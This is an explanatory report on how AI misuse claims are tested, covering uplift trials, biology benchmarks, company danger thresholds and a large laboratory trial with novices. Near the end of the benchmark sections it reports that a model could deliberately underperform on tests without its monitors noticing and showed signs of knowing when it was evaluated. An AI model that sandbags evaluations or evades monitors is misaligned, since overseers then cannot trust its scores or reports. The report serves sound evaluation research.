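# Testing claims of AI misuse: uplift trials and dangerous-capability evaluations

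## What a misuse claim says and which parts of it can be tested

An AI misuse claim is a statement that access to an AI model makes some deliberate harm more likely or more severe. Most of the debate concerns biological or chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. In 2023 a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares recount in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Since that year, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have tied their safeguards to what their models can do. Researchers have since tested models with exam questions, written planning exercises, simulated computer networks and hands-on laboratory work. Each method tests only some parts of a misuse claim.

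Suppose, as a harmless example, someone claims that a chatbot helps beginners repair bicycles. An experimenter recruits 200 people who have never repaired one and randomly assigns 100 to use the chatbot and the internet, and the other 100, the control group, to use only the internet. Everyone gets an afternoon to replace a broken gear cable. The uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 60 people succeed with the chatbot and 40 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the rate in the control group, is 1.5. This kind of experiment is called an uplift trial. A cheaper test would leave out the people and put 300 written questions about gears and brakes to the chatbot itself. A fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models is called a benchmark. Both methods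 are capability evaluations, which are any tests of what a model can do, with or without a human user.

Some writers, such as Chan and colleagues, use "uplift" more loosely, to mean the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. This definition doesn't include a comparison with a control group. The comparison matters because a chatbot that explains gear cables perfectly gives no uplift to people who would have found the same explanation in a video.

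A claim about weapons also needs a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, with what skills and resources, and by what steps. Chan and colleagues expect the help AI gives to differ a good deal between actors. A person working alone gains mainly information and troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and turn the same information into something usable. A state programme probably gains little in relative terms because it is already highly capable, though a modest gain there could matter more in absolute terms. A trial with students is therefore weak evidence about other actors.

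### The links in the claim

"AI will help people make biological weapons" sounds like a single forecast. For it to come true through to the harm itself, six things have to hold:

1. The model has the relevant knowledge.
2. A user can draw that knowledge out.
3. The user can carry out each step of the work.
4. The user can obtain the materials.
5. Somebody who wants to do harm tries.
6. Harm follows.

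A benchmark gives evidence about the model's knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested OpenAI's current flagship before release and published the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about 61% on a set of hard virology troubleshooting questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. This leaves little doubt that the model knows things that virologists know, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user would get, because SecureBio tested a version with some of the safeguards switched off and left out the questions that the model refused to answer. Newer benchmarks give the model a long task to carry out as an agent, such as rebuilding a published biological software tool. These also test the execution of steps, but only steps done on a computer.

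In a written trial, participants with and without access to a model answer questions or draft a plan, and experts grade the result. The participants do no lab work, so the grades show only whether they can obtain the knowledge and organize it on paper.

In a laboratory trial, participants carry out physical tasks on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of one such trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks. The trial measured the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it, so a low result could come from either. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though pictures of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. The organisers of a laboratory trial normally supply the room, equipment and materials, so the trial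 cannot show whether a malicious person could get hold of them. For biology, much of that question depends on DNA synthesis, the point at which, as Chan and colleagues put it, a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. Screening DNA orders is a safeguard at that point, and researchers can test it separately.

Experiments can't test whether anyone will try to misuse AI to cause mass harm, because that depends on people's intentions and researchers can't recruit people who intend mass murder. The evidence comes from incident data, meaning records of arrests, attacks and accounts that companies have closed. These records cover attempts that someone noticed and harms that took place. They have no control group, so when police find that an attacker used a chatbot, nobody can rerun the case without it to see whether the attack would still have happened.

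None of the four methods can measure how many people might attempt an attack only because a model made success seem more likely. The methods also cannot show that a given level of help would lead to a biological attack larger than any that has occurred. Researchers can only argue for that conclusion from history and models of disease spread.

### How gains multiply

Improvements at different links also multiply. In a hypothetical project with five steps, a person has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the rest, so their chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance of success at every step to 70%, a factor of 1.4, the chance of finishing rises by a factor of 1.4⁵, or roughly 5.4, to about 17%. If the model helps with only one step by the same amount, the chance of finishing rises by a factor of only 1.4.

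If one of the five steps is a bottleneck that the model doesn't help with, such as getting a material that only 2% of people could obtain, the overall chance of success cannot exceed 2%, even if the model makes the other four steps certain.

| Invented case | Without the model | With the model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps rise from 50% to 70% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| One step rises from 50% to 70%, four stay at 50% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 1.4 |
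| Four steps rise from 50% to 70%, one stays at 2% | 0.13% | 0.48% | 3.8 |
| All five steps rise from 50% to 70%, with three tries at each | 51% | 87% | 1.7 |

In the bottleneck case, the model nearly quadruples the chance of success, but that chance is still below half a percent. The same result can therefore support an alarming headline or a reassuring one. Which of the two facts matters depends on how many people try and how bad one success would be, neither of which a trial measures.

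The last row of the table allows three independent tries at each step, since real people who fail often try again, and assumes they can tell when a try has failed. The person without a model then finishes about half the time, and the same improvement per step raises the overall success rate by a factor of 1.7. The assumption that success at one step is independent of success at the others is also doubtful. If the same people succeed at every step, the overall rate rises only from 50% to 70%, a factor of 1.4. So small gains at single steps can add up to a large gain overall, but multiplying them together requires assumptions about retries and skill that the step results do not contain. Chan and colleagues ask future studies to measure planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, and they warn against directly comparing uplift figures from studies that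 cover different parts of the work.

### The thresholds companies have set

Companies state misuse claims most precisely in the policies that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has one threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI grades models as High or Critical in each of several fields. It does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The table takes the High wording from AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and the Critical wording from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in September.

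| Threshold | Who uses the model | What it helps with | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated; the help must be "significant" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Designing and deploying a new agent with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, with only 2023's AI models to hand |
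| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without a person | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | The bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations |
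| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a general goal | Finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and building working exploits, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack | Not stated |

Companies change the wording of these thresholds, so a verdict on a model applies to the wording in force when the company gave it. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the threat model more closely, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework by 18 August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). However, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still sorts its biology tests under High and Critical.

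The comparison column deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose 10% of novices could finish some task with the tools of 2021, 25% could finish it with open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and 26% could finish it with a company's new release. The release more than doubles the success rate relative to 2021, but adds only one percentage point to what people can already do with open-weight models. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is suited to measuring how far AI as a whole has changed the danger. Measuring whether one more release makes things worse requires a comparison with the open-weight models people already have. An uplift trial whose control group has only the internet measures neither exactly.

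### Showing danger and failing to rule it out

Companies' announcements have mostly said "we cannot rule out that this model gives dangerous help", which is a weaker claim than "this model gives dangerous help". For some years, low scores on knowledge benchmarks were an easy way to rule out danger, because knowledge is a necessary link in the chain and a model that clearly lacked it could not give much help. Once models overtook experts on most of these tests, as METR notes, companies could no longer use low scores this way. A high score removes that reason for confidence but leaves the rest of the chain as uncertain as before.

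Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could keep the lighter AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) safeguards only if Anthropic could show that its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model covers uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, probing by experts, virology tasks and several benchmarks. Anthropic had not found that Claude Opus 4 enabled anybody to build a weapon, but it could not rule out the level of uplift that called for ASL-3, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

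OpenAI took the same course two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that acts on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. A day later, Fortune (2025) reported that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Fortune defined High correctly but left out that OpenAI did not know whether the model met the definition.

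OpenAI was still taking this precaution in September 2026. It ran four tests of laboratory knowledge on GPT-6 Astra, and the model exceeded the threshold on three. OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High", but added that laboratory uplift studies might yet change that conclusion. On one of the three, a test of hands-on know-how, the threshold was 80%. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, but its score rose to 90% because OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. This is the right way to score a test meant to rule out danger, since a model that refuses to answer may well know the answer, but it would be wrong for a test meant to show danger. Without the adjustment, Astra exceeded the threshold on two of the four tests. OpenAI also thinks that two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold may have become too easy to be informative.

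In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from a weaker claim about its model Astra to a stronger one. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) had concluded that it met the threshold. The model and the threshold were the same on both dates, but OpenAI had gathered more evidence in between. In some of its further tests, which were led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI had thus established that Astra had a capability, which is a different claim from saying that malicious users would get past the safeguards and use it.

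A precautionary rating can still be reasonable. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance that its model gives dangerous help may sensibly pay for safeguards, given what is at stake. But the rating records a decision under uncertainty, and it becomes less informative over time. When each new model is rated High because nobody can rule out that it belongs there, the label no longer separates slightly worrying models from very worrying ones. In February 2026, Anthropic described a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research, where ruling a model out had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

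### What makes a claim checkable

A misuse claim can be tested when it names a user, a task, a comparison, a date and a result that would count against it. "AI will help people make biological weapons" has none of these. Testing it requires a much narrower claim, such as this one: people with a biology degree and no laboratory experience who use a particular model, as it stood in a particular month, will complete a harmless stand-in for one stage of the work within eight weeks at least 1.5 times as often as similar people who have only the internet. If a trial finds a ratio whose whole range of uncertainty lies below 1.5, the narrower claim is wrong.

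The date of a misuse claim is easy to overlook. According to METR's account of the laboratory trial, companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, so the result describes the models of mid-2025. The account also gives a reason to write predictions down beforehand. Most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had done so were surprised by the outcome, and several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. Without the recorded forecasts, many would probably have found the result unsurprising in hindsight.

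Company thresholds meet these conditions only in part. OpenAI's High level for biology specifies a user, a task and a comparison, but doesn't put a number on "meaningful" assistance. The cutoffs on individual benchmarks, often set at the score of an 80th-percentile expert, are numerical, but they measure the model's knowledge rather than a novice's success. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it made "measurable" one of five conditions a danger must meet before the company treats it as relevant. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong overall argument instead, while conceding that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. This approach has some merit,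 since a fixed test becomes outdated within months, but it also means that an outsider cannot say in advance what finding would put a model below the threshold.

Some of the newest tests have no such threshold. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a firm called Sequitur Research simulated several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms and measured how much of it the model could do unaided. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's comment that it has no threshold yet for "what would constitute concerning uplift". OpenAI may learn a good deal about the model from this test, but without a threshold, no score could count against a misuse claim.

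## Biological trials on paper and on computers

The cheapest biological tests need no laboratory. They include benchmarks, written attack plans graded by experts, and computer tasks that a person or a model can attempt, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. Tests of the model alone are quick enough to repeat for every release. For example, SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model.

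### Choices that change the result

Two teams could test the same model and report very different amounts of uplift, depending on whom they recruited. If novices in the control group score 5%, a model that brought everyone to full marks would multiply the score by 20. If the controls are experts who score 40%, it would multiply the score by only 2.5. Trials with novices therefore tend to produce larger ratios than trials with experts, even when the experts end up with better plans.

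The time limit can raise or lower the uplift a trial measures. A short limit favours people with a model, because asking a question is faster than searching for the answer. A longer one gives the control group time to catch up, but it also gives the model group time to ask the model more questions and check its answers against another model's.

Refusals can hide much of what a model can do. The model may decline a dangerous question, and separate filters, called classifiers, may block the conversation. A trial with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary user gets, while a trial with them off estimates what someone who got past them could get. Refusal rates can differ greatly between versions. SecureBio tests whether a model will help get dangerous DNA orders past screening software. With the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, although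 earlier pre-release models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout.

Testers also have to decide how to score a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. It scores 45% if a refusal counts as a wrong answer, 75% if the testers leave refusals out, and 85% if a refusal counts as a right answer. All three methods are in use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave models zero for refusing parts of a long virology problem. SecureBio leaves refusals out, and OpenAI counted them as correct on one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

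A benchmark comes with an answer key, but a written plan needs expert graders, who usually award points from a list. This rewards plans for covering many items, so a plan with nine of ten steps right may earn 90% and still be useless if the tenth step was essential. Anthropic found this problem in an early trial with novices, which it described in March 2025. Even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

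Trials also need rules for the control group. Zhang and colleagues told their controls to avoid even the AI summaries in Google's search results. This isolates the effect of the models, but by 2026 it also meant comparing them with a kind of internet search that many people no longer do.

### The written trials of 2024

Two written trials from early 2024 shaped the debate for the next year or so. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people plan attacks in teams of three. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Graders scored teams with one chatbot slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. The chatbots were public versions, and participants complained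 of refusals, so the trial tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. With only 12 teams across three conditions, one unusually able team could also shift an average.

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. The experts in that half used a research version that did not refuse their questions. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. With 25 people on each side, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. The study would therefore usually have missed a moderate gain.

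Both studies tested models that are now obsolete, but they still show two design flaws to avoid. Refusals interfered with the measurement in one study, and both were too small to rule out moderate uplift.

### The companies' trials since 2025

Anthropic has since run written trials with its safeguards in mind, first with novices and later with experts. The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, and this result was part of the evidence behind the company's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards. In a trial described in the Claude Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, people with PhD-level training worked on a virology task, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those without it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, reports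 a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with a model averaged 0.64 of the available marks and those without one averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference and a ratio of about 1.7.

The fall in the ratios from 2.5 to 1.7 as the models get stronger does not show that the models became less helpful, because Anthropic also changed the task and the participants. When the controls already earn 37% of the marks, even perfect scores in the other group would give a ratio of only 2.7. The absolute quality of the plans is more informative here, and Anthropic's graders judged none of the experts' plans fully viable.

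These trials bear directly on the thresholds that companies set for themselves, and they used real people doing something close to planning an attack. But the trials were small. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. The company being judged also chose the task, set the marking scheme and decided how much to publish, and it usually withheld the plans for security reasons. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic, but they can't tell whether a plan that earned 64% of the marks was nearly workable or hopeless.

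### Novices with a choice of models

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, ran a study that avoided several of these problems. They gave novices a choice of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and set eight groups of biology tasks with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the questions in six of the task sets. They alternated between working with the models and with the internet alone, so each person served as their own control. Another 47 people, who could program, worked on the long coding problems, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one condition.

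Accuracy was about 5% among the controls and just over 17% among novices with models, a risk ratio of about 3.4. The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they grow faster than the chance itself. The effect is still large. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is 2.63 to 6.87, well above 1, which would mean no difference.

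The novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. The table gives three of the larger gains and the exception.

| Task | Time allowed | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding problem on DNA fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
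| Long virology design problem | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Scores on the first two tests look low partly because the marking gives no partial credit. A participant has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries on a list of four, and about once in a thousand on a list of ten.

The long virology problem took up to 13 hours, longer than any other task, and most resembled a project, but models made no clear difference to the results. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so participants only had to read the information instead of searching for it. They also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the participants' version, and some models refused to help. These flaws make the result hard to interpret as evidence for or against uplift. The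 study's strong evidence for uplift comes from questions and coding tasks of five or six hours at most, and it does not show whether the uplift extends to longer work.

The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts averaged 22.2%. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology methods, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90, so it is unknown how the experts would have scored with the same amount of time.

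Most of the results come from those ten people. They answered hundreds of questions, enough to show that the models helped them, but ten people are too few to show much about how the benefit varies from person to person. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, which ordinary novices would lack. Participants were mostly paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. The researchers consider this a protection against cheating, but it also gave participants little reason to try hard. Somebody planning an attack would presumably be more motivated, with or without a model.

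The study also found that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The researchers conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The figure comes from comments that participants wrote after each task, and the suggested topics for those comments did not include refusals, so a participant who met one and was not bothered by it may not have mentioned it. The questions were also about legitimate biology with a possible harmful use, and a model that answers them may still refuse someone who openly asks for help with a weapon.

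### When the model does better without the novice

Zhang and colleagues found that the best model alone outscored novices using models on most of the tasks with available figures. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. A novice who had pasted in each question and copied the answer would probably have done better than the average participant.

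This is partly because the participants did not know when to trust the models. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who checks an expert-level answer will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, is a skill, and the novices in this trial were not especially good at it. Uplift measured in novices can therefore understate what the same model could give a more practised user. Uplift can also grow without any new model, as people get better at using existing ones.

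The models' solo scores can also mislead in the other direction. Each benchmark question identifies the problem and supplies the relevant facts. In a real project, someone has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately, and the model depends on that description. Benchmarks also don't show what happens after a wrong answer. Participants who used models and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. Each of those errors loses one mark on a test, but an unnoticed error in a chain of dependent steps can ruin everything that follows.

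On the task set from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the set had only 18 questions, so the difference is about one correct answer. The researchers also stopped collecting data for it early because a few participants had found the full questions online.

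### Why high scores stopped reassuring anyone

The Virology Capabilities Test shows that a benchmark can work as designed and still stop being useful as a safety test. Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to measure how well models troubleshoot practical problems in virology. People usually learn this kind of troubleshooting in the laboratory, and it was expected to be hard to get from a chatbot. A low score would have been reassuring, but the leading model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

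Later models moved further ahead of the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before GPT-6 Astra, scored higher than any individual expert on every knowledge benchmark in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores about 61% on the original test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores similarly. SecureBio has also written a second version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version too, so shortcuts probably explain little of its success.

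No one has worked out what the extra three points would mean for a person trying to do harm. The human scores no longer help, because no group of people scores higher than the models. The benchmark can still show differences in knowledge between models. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, did better than earlier models on virology and slightly better on human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a set of highly specialised questions.

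### What the replacement tests measure

SecureBio's ReproBAIT, one of the newer tests that set an agent a long task, requires the agent to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases doing better than the published tool. On the DNA-screening test, the same version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. That test is relevant to how someone might obtain materials, but it covers only the screening software, not the other checks a supplier might make on a customer.

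Other tests are designed to capture the messiness of laboratory data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks that use raw results from routine experiments, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published papers tend to leave out. OpenAI built it to measure how useful agents are to scientists, but interpreting such results is also relevant to misuse, since a novice with a failed experiment has this sort of evidence to show the model.

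OpenAI also puts more weight on original research in its latest system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at the life sciences, lists tests of protocols, troubleshooting and virology alongside newer ones on predicting how proteins behave. Turner describes two exploratory tests that the company added for GPT-6.2. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, so the model cannot have seen them in training, though with 21 cases a few lucky guesses would change the score considerably. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, which are scored separately for accuracy and novelty.

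The new tests address a different threat model from the older ones. The troubleshooting questions were meant to show whether a model could bring a beginner up to the level of a trained person. Predicting unpublished results matters more for someone trying to make something new, who is likely to be an expert already. The new tests therefore provide little evidence about novices, and a weak result on them would not invalidate the evidence from Zhang and colleagues.

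OpenAI also had two leading pandemic scientists ask an unrestricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra about existing and new biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative. This is one of the few reassuring findings in the card, but it rests on the judgement of two people, and OpenAI has good reasons not to publish what they asked or what the model answered. The simple prompts suit the adversary they had in mind but are a poor guide to what a specialist could get from the model with more effort.

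Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the older tests, which OpenAI uses for its High threshold. It did slightly better overall on the tests for the Critical threshold. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in its summary that GPT-6.2 meets the High threshold, whereas in September it had said only that GPT-6 Astra should be treated as High as a precaution. Higher scores on the High-level tests cannot explain the firmer wording.

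Mowshowitz also worries that the model may have recognised the tests and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the biology tests. But OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated. A developer who wants to rely on a low score from models like these therefore has to show that the model was trying. For most of the history of these benchmarks, a low score meant that the model had failed to find the answer.

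## Biological trials in the laboratory

Tests on paper and on computers don't show whether a beginner could carry out a plan in a laboratory. The largest published trial to test this, described in METR's account, had 153 novices. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Novices with AI models completed the full set of core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet, though they tended to get further through the tasks.

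### How the trial worked

The trial simulated a beginner trying to learn laboratory skills alone. Participants were adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were in a biological field, so they were more like the people with a basic technical background described in the companies' thresholds than like the general public.

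An independent statistician used a computer program to randomly assign 77 people to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. On average, random assignment evens out differences that are hard to measure, such as patience or steady hands. It also prevents the organisers from putting the most promising people in one group.

The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. This gave them time to fail, find out why and try again, which is where a model's advice might help most. Most earlier laboratory studies had been too small or too short to detect such a benefit.

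After a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants could work on three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. They could also attempt a fifth task, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The core tasks stand in for the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, Active Site used a virus that does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself. It also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that completing them all would not produce anything harmful. This separation made the trial less realistic, because nobody had to combine the stages into one project.

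Active Site supplied the equipment and materials but told participants only what each task should achieve. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Detailed instructions would have given both groups the kind of help the trial was designed to measure, as may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' long virology problem.

The group with models could use and switch between any models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. With the classifiers on, a low success rate might have shown only that they worked. The other group's devices blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging, so participants couldn't ask a friend who knew biology. Four people in this group later said they had occasionally used AI to study, but excluding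 them didn't change the conclusions. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before random assignment, so the groups differed in access to models but not in training.

The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. Two couriers collected the samples, and the staff tested mixed batches labelled with codes. Most of the success criteria were instrument readings, which leave little room for opinion. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they worked.

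Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began, and its full analysis plan before the analysts knew which group each participant had been in. After the last session, it lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. Active Site made both changes without knowing which group they would favour, so they cast little doubt on the result.

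### The planned results

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, because someone who fails at any of them cannot build a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this measure alone, models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

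| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

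None of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% succeeding with models and 55.3% without. The P value was 0.059, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. Active Site had chosen in advance to use a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also checks for worse performance, would have roughly doubled the P value.

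The analysis plan included a separate analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The main analysis counts the other 25 as failures, so that differences in who dropped out cannot make either group look better. Among the regular attenders, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. Four independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have about a 19% chance of producing at least one. But the group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Models probably helped with this task, but the evidence is not strong.

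Active Site had also registered a milestone partway through each task. A larger share of people with models than without reached it in cell culture (75% against 65%), in assembling DNA (29% against 24%) and in measuring RNA (18% against 9%). In virus production, ten people in each group reached it. None of these differences was significant either.

### Analyses added afterwards

So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues added a post-hoc analysis, one chosen after seeing the data. Such analyses deserve less weight because researchers who already know the results can unintentionally choose a method that shows an effect.

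This analysis combined all five tasks in a single statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. It could therefore use every success and failure in the trial instead of only nine completions. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with access to AI was 1.42 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions are right. The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence, but it measures something different. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that AI helped at all.

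Combining the tasks makes the estimates more precise, but only if AI has a broadly similar effect on each. The estimate of 1.32 depends heavily on tasks such as cell culture, where many people succeeded. The raw count for the full sequence shows a slight difference in the opposite direction.

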